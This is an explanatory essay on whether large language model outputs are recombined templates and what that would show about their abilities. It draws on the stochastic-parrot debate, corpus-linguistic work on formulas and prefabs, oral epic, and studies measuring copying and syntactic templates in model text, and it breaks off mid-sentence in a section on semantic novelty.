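# Are large language model outputs recombined templates, and what would that show about their abilities?

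## The argument from templated text to limited ability

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one small piece at a time, using statistical patterns from a very large body of earlier writing. Much of their prose sounds formulaic. Some critics conclude that the models only recombine stock material, and therefore cannot reason, invent, or do anything that the material does not already contain. Others agree that the prose sounds formulaic but reject the conclusion.

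Templated text is easy to recognise. Here is an invented answer, in the style of many chatbots, to someone who wants to keep houseplants alive during a two-week holiday. Italics mark the parts specific to the topic.

> Great question! Keeping *your houseplants alive* while *you're away* can feel tricky, but with a little planning it's very doable. Here are a few tips:
>
> 1. Start with *a deep watering*. This ensures that *the soil stays moist for the first week*.
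> 2. Consider *moving the pots out of direct sun*. This can help *slow evaporation*.
> 3. Don't forget *to ask a neighbour*. Even *one visit* can make a big difference.
>
> Remember, the key is *preparation*. Would you like me to *draw up a watering schedule*?

If we replace the italicized text with advice for a long flight with a toddler (start with a nap, consider an aisle seat, don't forget snacks), the rest can stay almost the same. A template is a pattern like this, reused across many texts, with some fixed parts and some open parts called slots. The example has templates in its wording ("can make a big difference") and its layout (the greeting, the numbered tips, the closing offer). Recombination means putting together parts or patterns from the training data to make a new output.

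Verse shows the same thing. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper had Anthropic's model Claude name the American president of 1880 in iambic pentameter and then criticise the result. The critique cited "lofty seat" and "bygone days" as clichés and said the poem "reads like it was assembled from stock phrases rather than crafted with care".

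### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the text so far ends with "Here are a few", the model might give 0.6 to "tips", 0.2 to "ways" and 0.1 to "ideas", and spread the last 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. In the next step, called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A temperature setting, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "tips" rises from 0.6 to about 0.88. Low temperatures favour the most common phrasing, and high ones make rarer wording more likely.

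The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. They do this by reducing the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the true next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the true token a probability of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.51, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs a penalty of 4.6. The formula has no terms for phrases, grammar or facts, so training favors whatever lowers the average penalty.

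Pretraining yields a base model, which makes a poor assistant. For her column in The Argument, Piper installed the small base model GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, she got a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Piper explains that the text after a question on the web is often not the answer.

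Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Piper calls instruction tuning, gets the model into the habit of answering prompts. Developers pair example prompts with the responses the model should give, and continue training it to predict the tokens of those responses. In preference optimization, people or a reward model (a second model that imitates their judgments) compare responses, and training makes the favoured ones more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, lists sources of these scores, including code tests, automated theorem provers, exam questions and human ratings. Preference optimization and RL overlap, since human ratings can serve as the reward. Unlike pretraining, RL on code tests rewards a program for passing its tests, whether or not its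 wording resembles anything in the training text.

### Capability and typical output

All of this training changes what a model is likely to write, which is different from what it is able to write. Capability here means what a system can do with suitable prompting, sampling, time and tools. Typical output is what it does when nobody asks for anything special. The houseplant answer is typical output, like the same four sentences a radiologist may put in most of her reports. We would learn little from those reports about how she handles a strange case.

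In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) points out that developers' claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite benchmarks, and she holds that these claims are unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system beats chance. She offers another explanation for apparent reasoning, which is that the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She has a point about extrapolation, since a good score on one set of questions does not guarantee a good score on a different kind. But the demand for a theory seems too strong, because people credited one another with arithmetic long before anyone had a theory of how brains do it. If a model solves a problem whose solution was not in its training data, then it can solve that problem, though it is uncertain how many others it can solve.

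### The three premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most of what language models write is recombined templates.
2. Text of this kind shows that the model works by filling templates.
3. A system that works by filling templates cannot do what departs from its stock of them.

Therefore language models lack the abilities that people claim for them, such as reasoning through an unfamiliar problem or having a new idea.

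A reader can accept or reject each premise separately. Premise 1 concerns the text, which researchers can measure. Premise 2 is an inference from the text to the process that produced it. This inference is risky because a sonnet, for example, has a rigid form that doesn't show how the poet found the words. Premise 3 concerns the limits of a certain kind of process, and someone could accept the first two premises and still deny it. The AI researcher François Chollet pictures a model as a store of small programs, and the writer Thane Ruthenis pictures it as a database of templates. Both accept something like premise 2, and then have to say how much a model can do with the stored material.

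The word "most" also leaves a gap in the argument. Even if four fifths of a model's sentences follow templates, the rest may be produced in some other way and could contain new ideas. To close the gap, premise 2 has to cover everything the model does. The word "template" can also shift in meaning during the argument. Premise 1 is most plausible when it refers to wording and layout, as in the houseplant answer. But reusing sentence frames doesn't obviously limit a model's mathematical ability, because the same frame ("First, note that…") can introduce a trivial remark or the decisive step of a proof. The conclusion follows only if the templates are patterns of thought, such as solution methods, which are much harder to identify from the prose.

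At least one famous program does fit all three premises. Joseph Weizenbaum published the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, and Bender describes its rules. Some swapped pronouns and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" drew the response "What makes you think I hate you?" Others attached a ready-made sentence to a keyword, so the word "everybody" could bring up "Who in particular are you thinking of?" ELIZA could not do long division, because none of its rules covered it. But we know how ELIZA worked from its rules, not from its output. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had the output in front of her, asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her private conversations with it. Bender holds that today's chatbots also only manipulate linguistic form, though they draw their linguistic information from training text instead of rules. That may be so, but premise 2 has to establish it, and nobody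 can read a model's billions of weights the way Weizenbaum could read his rules.

### The stochastic parrot

The argument's best-known precursor is the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asks whether language models have grown too big, and much of it deals with energy use, the biases of web text, undocumented training data, and the harm convincing machine-written text can do. It defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings from their context. It argues that languages pair form with meaning but the training data contain only form, so the models have no access to meaning and get high scores on tests of language understanding by manipulating form.

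The parrot metaphor appears in a passage on why readers still find the output coherent. People who interpret language build a partial model of whoever produced it, with beliefs and intentions, even when no such person exists. According to the paper, the text they are reading comes from "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from the training data, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine" and "without any reference to meaning".

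This is a claim about process as well as text, so it resembles premises 1 and 2 together. But Bender and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that the models do not understand, and they worry about the models partly because the text is so persuasive. They allow that a large model may manipulate form well enough to pass tests meant to require understanding. The only limit they place on ability is that models succeed only on tasks where manipulating form is enough.

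Bender and Alexander Koller, in the 2020 paper from which the parrot paper takes its theory of meaning, imagined an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two islands but never sees what the messages are about. They thought it would be unable to build a coconut catapult from instructions. Gyges replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build one, along with many things of similar complexity, though not always well. Models can evidently learn more from form alone than the octopus story allowed for. Gyges also objects to the argument's scope. If "language model" means a system trained on string prediction, the argument no longer covers the leading models, which have also learned from images and from RL. Extending it to them would require premises that the paper does not supply.

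Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, have since gone in different directions. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) includes an October 2024 interview in which Costello asks whether the parrot isn't producing something novel all the time. Bender answers that this is what "stochastic" means: the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". Her answer corrects the common misreading that the phrase alleges verbatim copying, and it means that no count of original sentences could be evidence against the phrase. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru is still telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", a claim about superintelligence that does not settle how models produce text. Mitchell signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*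 (Manheim, 2026), a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues advises against autonomous AI agents on safety grounds and assumes that the models can do far more than parrot.

### Seven claims under one name

Manheim's main purpose is to take the slogan apart. He finds seven claims in it and gives each a verdict.

| Claim | What it asserts about language models | Manheim's current verdict |
|---|---|---|
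| Markovian | Token follows token by transition statistics from the training data | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent competence is a brittle surface pattern that collapses on unfamiliar input | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | The inner process is the wrong kind for reasoning, however good the output | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot truly update beliefs, because their weights are fixed after training | Dead |
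| Teleological | They pursue no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social normative | They cannot answer for their statements, as a participant in reasoning must | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable |

One person may call a chatbot a stochastic parrot because nobody can hold it to account, and another because they expect it to fail on unfamiliar mathematics. A run of mathematical successes should change the second person's mind but not the first's. Manheim uses Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for groups that an ambiguous word unites in this way, and complains that critics who lose the argument on one meaning can switch to another without saying so.

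Only the Markovian, unreasoning and optimization-artifact claims matter for templates. The Markovian claim is the most literal version of premise 2. It describes older n-gram models well, since they predicted each word from counts of how often it had followed the preceding few words, usually five or fewer. Mathematically, a model with a fixed context window is still a Markov chain, with the whole window as its state. This doesn't show that the model uses templates, because almost no long window occurs twice, so there are no counts to look up and the model has to compute its probabilities some other way. A commenter under Manheim's post objects that Bender and colleagues never made the Markovian claim, and the 2021 paper supports the objection, since it contrasts n-gram models with newer models that have much larger windows. Still, "stitching together" is a natural description of an n-gram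 model, and many people who repeat the phrase seem to have something like that in mind.

Manheim's example of someone who makes the unreasoning claim is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks. Marcus grants that the models have rich internal representations but argues that they are the wrong kind. He thinks reasoning requires explicit symbols, including variables and rules that apply to whatever value a variable holds. A defender of the three-premise argument would do well to adopt this view, because it gives a reason why the stock should be a limit, which premise 3 lacks. A system without variables might complete every pattern it has met and still be unable to apply a rule to arbitrary new contents. Marcus also treats his view as one that evidence could refute.

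The matching prediction from the optimization-artifact claim is that competence will collapse when problems move away from the training distribution. Manheim thinks this claim is weakening, citing the level models have reached in contest and research mathematics. Forecasts of this type have a poor record. The same commenter recalls that Bender and Koller said no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". One failed forecast does not refute premise 3, but it is a reason to ask for experiments before accepting a limit derived from the nature of the system.

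### A training task and an inner process

Many people now make the point in more technical terms, saying that a model just predicts the next token. Tyler Austin Harper, in The Atlantic in June 2025, described models as "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper replied in The Argument that prediction describes only the first stage of training, and that today's chatbots will, on request, write grammatical text that is deliberately surprising in its context. On her account, prediction is a capacity that the model has and can even use in reverse, to choose unlikely words. A reader commented that every model at every stage still outputs a distribution over next tokens, and that fine-tuning merely shifts it. The reader is right about the output format, but after reinforcement learning a token can have a high probability because tokens like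 it led to working programs, and calling that a guess about which word is likely to follow describes it poorly.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander gives a more general reply that would hold even for a model with only pretraining. He argues that calling a model a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also organises itself during a person's life by trying to predict its next sensations. A child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still doing addition.

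His evidence from inside a model is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The line break is a token, so this is ordinary next-token prediction. A table of which tokens tend to precede line breaks would predict them badly. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line, represents the character count along a helical curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Nobody designed this method of counting characters. It developed during training because counting helps the model predict line breaks.

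Alexander's reply refutes the inference from "trained to predict text" to "works by stitching text together", but it does not show that models avoid templates. Evolution produced reflexes as well as arithmetic, and storing some stock phrases would help a model predict text that is full of them. The line-break study concerns one small formatting skill, and a model could count characters as the study describes and still write essays from templates.

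Piper also argues from results, challenging the conclusion directly without addressing the premises. While she wrote, Claude was modifying a video game for her. It had helped to add three dozen minor characters, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the fault and fixed it. A sceptical reader replied that such tasks are probably well represented in the training data, and he may be right here. But if every success is taken, after the fact, as evidence that the stock contained what was needed, premise 3 rules nothing out. For it to rule something out, a sceptic has to say beforehand what the stock contains and name a task outside it.

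## What counts as a template

A sceptic who wants to specify a model's stock of templates in advance has to decide what counts as a template. It could be a phrase, a sentence pattern, an essay outline or a way of solving a problem. The claim that a model only recombines its stock means something different in each case.

One expression can follow several kinds of pattern at once. Gries (2008), in *Phraseology and linguistic theory*, uses the phrase "eke out a living". The whole phrase is a fixed string of words. If we leave the object open, "eke out an existence" follows the same pattern. If we leave the verb open too, "wipe out a debt" also fits, and if we leave the particle "out" open as well, "pick up a parcel" fits. More sentences match the pattern at each step, so we can't say whether a writer is using a template until we have decided which parts a template can leave open.

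### From word strings to solution methods

At the lowest level, a template is a repeated string of words. In *Notes on the History of Corpus Linguistics and Empirical Semantics*, Stubbs (2007) found "there is still a long way to go" twenty times in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of spoken and written English. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares collections of model-written and human-written text, chatbots from several companies often use the formula "testament to", while "a testament to the" never occurs in the human reference corpus.

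At the next level up, a phrase has a slot. Evert (2024) gives the example "X is the new Y", which covers both "orange is the new black" and "comedy is the new rock'n'roll". Some of these frames have a meaning that none of their words has alone. In *A Model of Idiomaticity*, Warren cites an example from earlier work, "What is this scratch doing on the table?", which is worded as a question but is a complaint. A frame can also let readers understand a new use of a word. Stubbs quotes a writer who "unpeeled my way through the sodden address book". "Unpeel" is not normally a verb of motion, but readers understand it because they know "made my way" and "forced my way".

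A template that lets every word vary and fixes only the grammar is a part-of-speech sequence. "The weary traveler" and "a clever fox" share no words, but both are a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun.

Templates larger than a sentence include layouts and plots. The five-paragraph essay, with its introduction, three points and conclusion, is a layout. A reader commenting on the essay *The growth of template rhetoric in an AI society* (2026) remarks that schools have drilled it into students for a couple of generations. The classic detective story is a plot template in which someone finds a body, the detective questions a closed circle of suspects, and the culprit turns out to be a person the reader had dismissed.

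The most abstract templates considered here are methods for solving a type of problem. If one pipe fills a tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6, we add the rates to get 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank per hour, so together they take 2 hours. The same steps work for two painters painting a fence. The sequence of steps is fixed, and the slots hold the workers, the job and the times. Two solutions can follow this template without sharing a phrase.

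Conversely, problems with similar wording can need different solutions. Suppose one towel dries on a line in 3 hours and another dries in 6. How long do both take if they hang side by side? The wording is close to that of the pipe problem, but the answer is 6 hours because each towel dries independently. Someone who recognises the wording and adds the rates will get it wrong.

Complaints about AI prose often treat templates at one level, such as wording, as evidence of templates at another, such as argument. *The growth of template rhetoric in an AI society* starts with examples of wording and sentence shape: words such as "delve", lists of three and the construction "Not X but Y". It then says of language models that "Nothing is left but templates", which would have to include their choice of argument.

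### Copying, paraphrase, rules and analogy

Verbatim copying reproduces every word, while a template leaves some words open, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) gave the open model OLMo-7B the beginnings of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. One original put the average asking rent for industrial space in Peterson at $5.94 per square foot a year. The model reproduced the sentence with a rent of $13.92. In another passage it replaced "shy" with "timid". A test for exact copying misses both cases, so Shaib and colleagues also test for style memorization, in which the output has the same sequence of parts of speech as the source. The rent sentence counts as style memorization, although it is hard to see it as anything but a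 copy with a wrong number.

A paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its form. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, pair "We must carefully observe the rules" with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care", which has a different grammatical pattern. "We can barely see the stars" has the same pattern as the original but an unrelated meaning. Meaning and grammar are also at least partly separable inside a model. To estimate each sentence's meaning, the researchers averaged DeepSeek-V3's internal representations of its translations into six languages. When they removed this estimate, the representations of sentences with matching grammar stayed about as similar as before. Removing a comparable estimate of the grammar reduced the similarity between sentences with matching meaning more, so the two are not fully separate.

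A rule applies to any value of the right kind. For example, column addition works on numbers that nobody has ever written down. A template can be much narrower if whoever uses it can fill the slots only with familiar items. But a solution template whose slots accept any value is a rule with variables, which Gary Marcus thinks language models lack. If models can fill their solution templates with arbitrary contents, they are following rules, and calling those rules templates doesn't show that the models are less capable. If they can't, the sceptic should be able to name contents on which they will fail.

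An analogy applies the relations in one case to another. An engineer who understands water in pipes may reason about an electric circuit by treating voltage as pressure and current as flow. An analogy needs only one earlier case, while a template is a pattern that has already recurred. An engineer who has treated twenty circuits this way is probably now using a template rather than drawing an analogy.

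### A formal definition

Shaib and colleagues define templates precisely enough to count them. Let T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) be a sequence of tokens, and let f be a function that replaces the tokens with more abstract items. A template is a run of items in f(T) that occurs at least τ times, where τ (tau) is a threshold that the researcher chooses. For syntactic templates, f is a program that labels each token with its part of speech, using the 36 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated collection of English. Among these tags, DT is a determiner, JJ an adjective, NN a singular noun, VBD a past-tense verb and IN a preposition.

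Two sentences from Acevedo and colleagues are enough to work through the definition by hand.

| Tag | DT | JJ | NN | VBD | IN | DT | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | The | weary | traveler | stopped | at | an | inn |
| Sentence 2 | A | clever | fox | hid | behind | a | bush |

The sentences share no words, so if f leaves the words unchanged, no string of two or more words recurs and the text has no templates of that length. If f produces tags, both sentences become DT JJ NN VBD IN DT NN. A run of six tags can start at the first or second word, which gives DT JJ NN VBD IN DT and JJ NN VBD IN DT NN. Each run occurs once per sentence, and so twice in the text, which means the text has two six-tag templates if τ = 2 and none if τ = 3.

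We add a third sentence, "He wrote a long letter yesterday", with the tags PRP VBD DT JJ NN RB (PRP is a pronoun and RB an adverb). There are still no six-tag templates at τ = 3. But DT JJ NN, the pattern of "a long letter", now occurs three times, so the text has a three-tag template. Short patterns recur more often than long ones, so the number of templates depends on the pattern length as well as the threshold.

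Tags are only a rough guide to grammar. Acevedo and colleagues point out that "I ate the mango with a spoon" gets the same tags as "I liked the twist in the plot", although "with a spoon" describes the eating and "in the plot" describes the twist. The tagging program also makes mistakes.

In practice, Shaib and colleagues search for runs of four to eight tags and keep the 100 most frequent, so τ depends on the sample. In their film-review data, the rarest of the hundred appeared four times. Every large body of text has a hundred most frequent sequences, so this procedure will find templates in any of them, but the share of texts that contain one can vary. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) applies the procedure to two sets of model-written children's stories. For templates six tags long, every story in the older set, TinyStories, contained at least one, compared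 with 88.9% in the newer SimpleStories. This may be partly because "once upon a time" appears in 59% of the TinyStories. Longer texts also have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues report templates per word too.

A syntactic template may occasionally affect a model's answer as well as its phrasing. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject area during training, and that this association sometimes overrides the meaning of a prompt. This finding concerns particular errors and doesn't show that models use only such associations.

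### The problem of triviality

Nearly all text is recombined at the level of single words. George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* almost entirely in words that other people had used before her. If templates can be very abstract, every sonnet fits the template "fourteen lines that develop a theme", and every proof, from a homework exercise to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, fits "start from the assumptions, take valid steps, arrive at the theorem".

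The formal definition can be made trivial in the same way. If f replaces every token with the same symbol, all text consists of one repeated template. Models then mainly produce templates, but so do human writers. The claim is informative only if it specifies the level of abstraction and what the models are being compared with.

Repeated part-of-speech sequences are weaker evidence of a shared stock of templates than they would be if writers chose tags at random. With 36 tags, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible sequences of length six, but grammar rules out most of them. No ordinary English sentence contains six determiners in a row, and after "the old" a noun is much more likely than a past-tense verb.

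Shaib and colleagues' data illustrate how much grammar limits sentence patterns. They tagged 10 billion tokens of Dolma, the pretraining data of OLMo, and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. The list covers only about one in 43,500 of the possible sequences, but it included roughly a third of the non-template sequences they sampled at random for comparison. A match between a model's sentence pattern and its training data is therefore weak evidence by itself, because it mostly shows that the model writes English.

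One possible baseline is chance. Gries counts a combination of words as a "phraseologism" only if it occurs more often than we would expect from the frequencies of its parts. In the 6,051,206 sentence units that he searched, forms of "run" occur in 38,088 and "amok" in 43. If the two were independent, we would expect them to occur together in about 0.27 units (38,088 × 43 / 6,051,206), but they occur together in 40.

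Gries raises the worry that a definition as broad as his might make everything in language phraseological. He has two further conditions to prevent this. The combination must work as a unit of meaning, which excludes frequent strings such as "of the", and it must contain at least one specific word. The second condition also excludes every syntactic template as Shaib and colleagues define it. Neither definition is wrong, but a percentage measured with one can't support a claim about the other. People who call chatbot prose templated rarely specify what Gries asks researchers to state: which elements they count, how many, how often they must occur together, how far apart they may be, how much they may vary, and whether they must form a unit of meaning.

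Human writers also repeat patterns more often than chance would predict, so for a claim about models, a comparison with people writing the same kind of text is more useful. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) compares human text with model-regenerated text from the same domain on several measures of grammatical complexity. The model text varied less and had fewer extreme cases. Although both sets follow the same grammar, the result is informative because it specifies a level of analysis (syntax) and a comparison (human text in that domain). Shaib and colleagues compare model-written summaries with human-written ones for the same reason.

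### Ready-made phrases in human language

People also speak and write in ready-made phrases. In 1983 the linguists Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder pointed out that grammar permits far more sentences than native speakers find natural. *On Speech Formulas and Linguistic Competence* (Pawley, 1985) gives an example from a speaker's story that begins "I had four uncles". Pawley's rewording, "The brothers of my parents were four", is grammatical but sounds like a bad translation. Pawley and Syder concluded that speakers know a great many memorised sequences and partly filled sentence stems in addition to words and grammar.

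In 1991 the corpus linguist John Sinclair described two principles of language production. Under the open choice principle, speakers pick words one at a time to fill the positions that grammar allows. Under the idiom principle, they draw on "semi-preconstructed phrases that constitute single choices", even though the phrases look as if they could be taken apart. Sinclair thought speakers alternate between the two.

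Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren (2000), in *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle*, tried to measure how much text each principle accounts for by counting "prefabs", which they defined as combinations of at least two words that native speakers prefer to an alternative that could have meant the same. Wiktorsson (2002), in *Register Differences between Prefabs in Native and EFL English*, explains that the analyst replaces a word with a synonym and counts the combination as a prefab if this changes its meaning or function or makes it unidiomatic. The analyst then estimates what share of the words belongs to prefabs. In the invented sentence "On the other hand, the committee ignored the hard facts", six of the ten words belong to the prefabs "on the other hand" and "hard facts", because nobody says "on the different hand" and "difficult facts" means something else.

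On average, about half of the spoken and written text in Erman and Warren's sample was prefabricated. The share depends on the definition and the counting procedure. Erman and Warren included contractions such as "I'm" and "didn't", which Wiktorsson left out, and Pauline Foster's 2001 count, which used a different procedure, came to 32%. If ready-made phrasing showed a lack of ability, even the lower figure would imply that the people in these samples lacked ability too.

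Erman and Warren's figure of one half isn't comparable to a model's template rate, though, because their method relies on a person's judgment about particular words, and a syntactic template has no fixed words. Replacing words in "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with synonyms would spoil little or nothing, but the sentence is full of common tag sequences.

The share of prefabs in a text is also a poor measure of how well its writer knows the language. In an earlier study, Wiktorsson applied the method to 16 essays by American students and 19 by Swedish students of English, nearly 11,000 words in each group. The proportion of prefabricated language was the same in both, but about 93% of the distinct lexical prefabs in each group did not occur in the other. Small samples exaggerate this figure, because most phrases turn up only once or twice in 11,000 words. The Swedish students also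 used more phrases typical of speech. If the overall share can't distinguish native writers from learners, we are unlikely to learn much about a model from it.

### What the phrases do for a speaker

Pawley also has evidence about how people produce speech. He transcribed a New Zealander of about 70 remembering a childhood party, then broke the passage into clauses and matched each to a formula. For example, the more sips Uncle Bert took from a black bottle, "the worse the stories got", which fits the formula "the more…, the worse…". Pawley says that fluent speech comes in bursts of about three to ten words, and that speakers usually pause when a phrase contains more than one or two new words. He thinks this is because people can plan only a little new language at once, so ready-made clauses free their attention for the order of the story, the rhythm and the occasional carefully chosen word.

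This explanation doesn't transfer easily to models. A standard language model uses the same layers to produce every token, whether it ends a cliché or begins a new idea, so its text contains no pauses to measure. The written words alone are weaker evidence. Stubbs (2003) warns that even in human text, recurrent word chains are evidence of linguistic units but not necessarily units themselves, and that the units in speakers' minds are probably more abstract.

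Pawley's formulas also involve meaning, which string counts leave out. He defines a formula as a conventional form paired with a conventional idea, so "good morning" is a formula as a greeting but not as a remark about the weather. Emily Bender, who holds that chatbots manipulate only form, could accept everything Pawley says about people and still deny that models have formulas in his sense. Research on people can't settle that dispute, but it does show that speakers can rely heavily on stock phrases and still have something to say.

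### Children and epic singers

Slot filling may also be a stage on the way to more general abilities. Warren summarises the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account, in which children learning to talk begin by repeating whole adult utterances. After hearing a word in several contexts, they work out what the uses have in common, and only then produce combinations they have never heard. Frames such as "Me wanna ___" come in between, and Wiktorsson mentions this one as an item that a child may store and later lose.

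Elena Lieven and colleagues (2003), in *Early syntactic creativity*, studied this in one two-year-old. They recorded an hour of her talk and compared it with recordings and a diary from the previous six weeks. Of her 295 multi-word utterances, 37% did not appear in full in the earlier records. About three quarters of these new utterances differed from something she had said before by a single change, usually one substituted word. A critic could with some justice have called her a template filler, though she presumably went on to learn English normally.

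Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky doubt that children can learn grammar just by abstracting from stored utterances, and think they rely on inborn grammatical knowledge. Children also differ from models in ways that complicate the comparison. A child who says "me wanna biscuit" wants a biscuit and finds out whether the sentence got her one. She also hears only a tiny fraction of the number of words that a large model trains on. The model could therefore store many more ready-made patterns and might have less need to generalise from them. Tomasello's account shows that a learner can get from frames to general grammar, but not that every learner does.

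Oral epic is the most elaborate human case. In the 1920s and 1930s the classicist Milman Parry argued that the Homeric poems grew out of a tradition in which poets composed from stock phrases as they performed. Achilles is "swift-footed" in some lines and "brilliant" in others, and according to Parry the choice depends largely on how much of the line the poet still has to fill. To study such a tradition, Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, and Lord described the results in *The Singer of Tales* (1960). The singers combined formulas that filled a line or half-line, stock scenes such as the arming of a hero or the gathering of an army, and inherited plots. They often said they repeated a song word for word, but the recordings showed they recomposed it each time.

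Homer scholars faced the triviality problem too. In the 1960s Joseph Russo proposed counting recurring patterns of grammar and metre as formulas, even where the words differed. Critics objected that the metre and the Greek language might produce such patterns in any poet's work.

Parry once had the singer Avdo Međedović listen to another man perform a song Avdo didn't know, then asked him to sing it. Avdo's version had more than 6,000 lines, compared with about 2,300 in the original, with fuller descriptions and more attention to what the characters felt. He used formulas at every level from the half-line to the plot, and he produced a new poem. But he was retelling a traditional story to people who valued tradition, so the performance doesn't show how he would have managed a kind of story for which he had no stock scenes.

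## How much model text is copied or templated

Studies of stock material in model text measure novelty or diversity. Novelty studies compare a model's output with its training data, or with a large sample of the web if the developer keeps the data private. Diversity studies compare outputs with one another. Text can be novel without being diverse, as it would be if a model answered every request for a story with the same new story. A model that recited a different encyclopedia article each time would produce diverse text, but all of it would be copied. Premise 1, that models recombine patterns from existing text, requires both that patterns recur across outputs and that they have a source in the training data.

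### Exact copying

Early studies counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The share of new n-grams depends heavily on n, because almost any two-word sequence has appeared somewhere before but hardly any twenty-word sequence has. McCoy and colleagues measured this share in their 2023 RAVEN study. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that McCoy's team found GPT-2 tended to copy large chunks of its training text and had trouble staying coherent where its wording was newest. Merrill and colleagues (2024) also examined the probabilities that models assign to n-grams in their training data. Lu and colleagues (2024) turned n-gram novelty into a score for writing, the Creativity Index, which checks fragments of a text against a corpus of trillions of tokens.

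Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, looked for copying in the ordinary output of commercial chatbots. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday prompts and searched 10 terabytes of web text for passages from the answers. A character counted as reproduced if it belonged to a string of at least 50 characters that appears word for word on the web. For example, one model-written tutorial on changing a flat tire included "to remove the flat tire and replace it with a spare". That 51-character string also appears in an online guide to the same job.

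The average share of reproduced text ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a reproduced string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Encyclopedia entries overlapped with the web by 27% on average, while half of the short stories had no 50-character match. Aerni and colleagues found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations between people and older chatbots.

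Some of these matches must be coincidences, since 50 characters is only about eight to ten words and many idioms are that long. To estimate how many, Aerni and colleagues collected stories, film reviews and simple explanations that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The models reproduced more strings than the people did, and usually longer ones. The longest matches were in the human texts, which Aerni and colleagues attributed to plagiarism. Memorisation also seems to play a part, since the overlap in news articles written by models was almost twice as high for events from before their training data ended as for later events.

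The percentages are minimums, because the web sample stops in March 2022 and the models had also trained on later and private text. But the true figures would have to be several times higher for most of this text to count as copied. Looser matching adds little. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B continue passages that occur especially often in its training data, it completed 5.3% of them word for word. Including style memorization raised the figure to 6.4%.

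Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested how often a model copies its training data when it is nearly certain of the next word, which is where we might expect copying to be most common. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continue Wikipedia passages on four technical subjects, 800 times in all. They then searched its training data for every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred there, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search index divided text into tokens differently from the model and could miss matches. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which a model can do confidently without reciting its training data.

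### Similar meaning

A search for exact strings misses paraphrases. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore measured novelty by meaning. They used an embedding, φ, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For an output y and a training corpus C, they define novelty as

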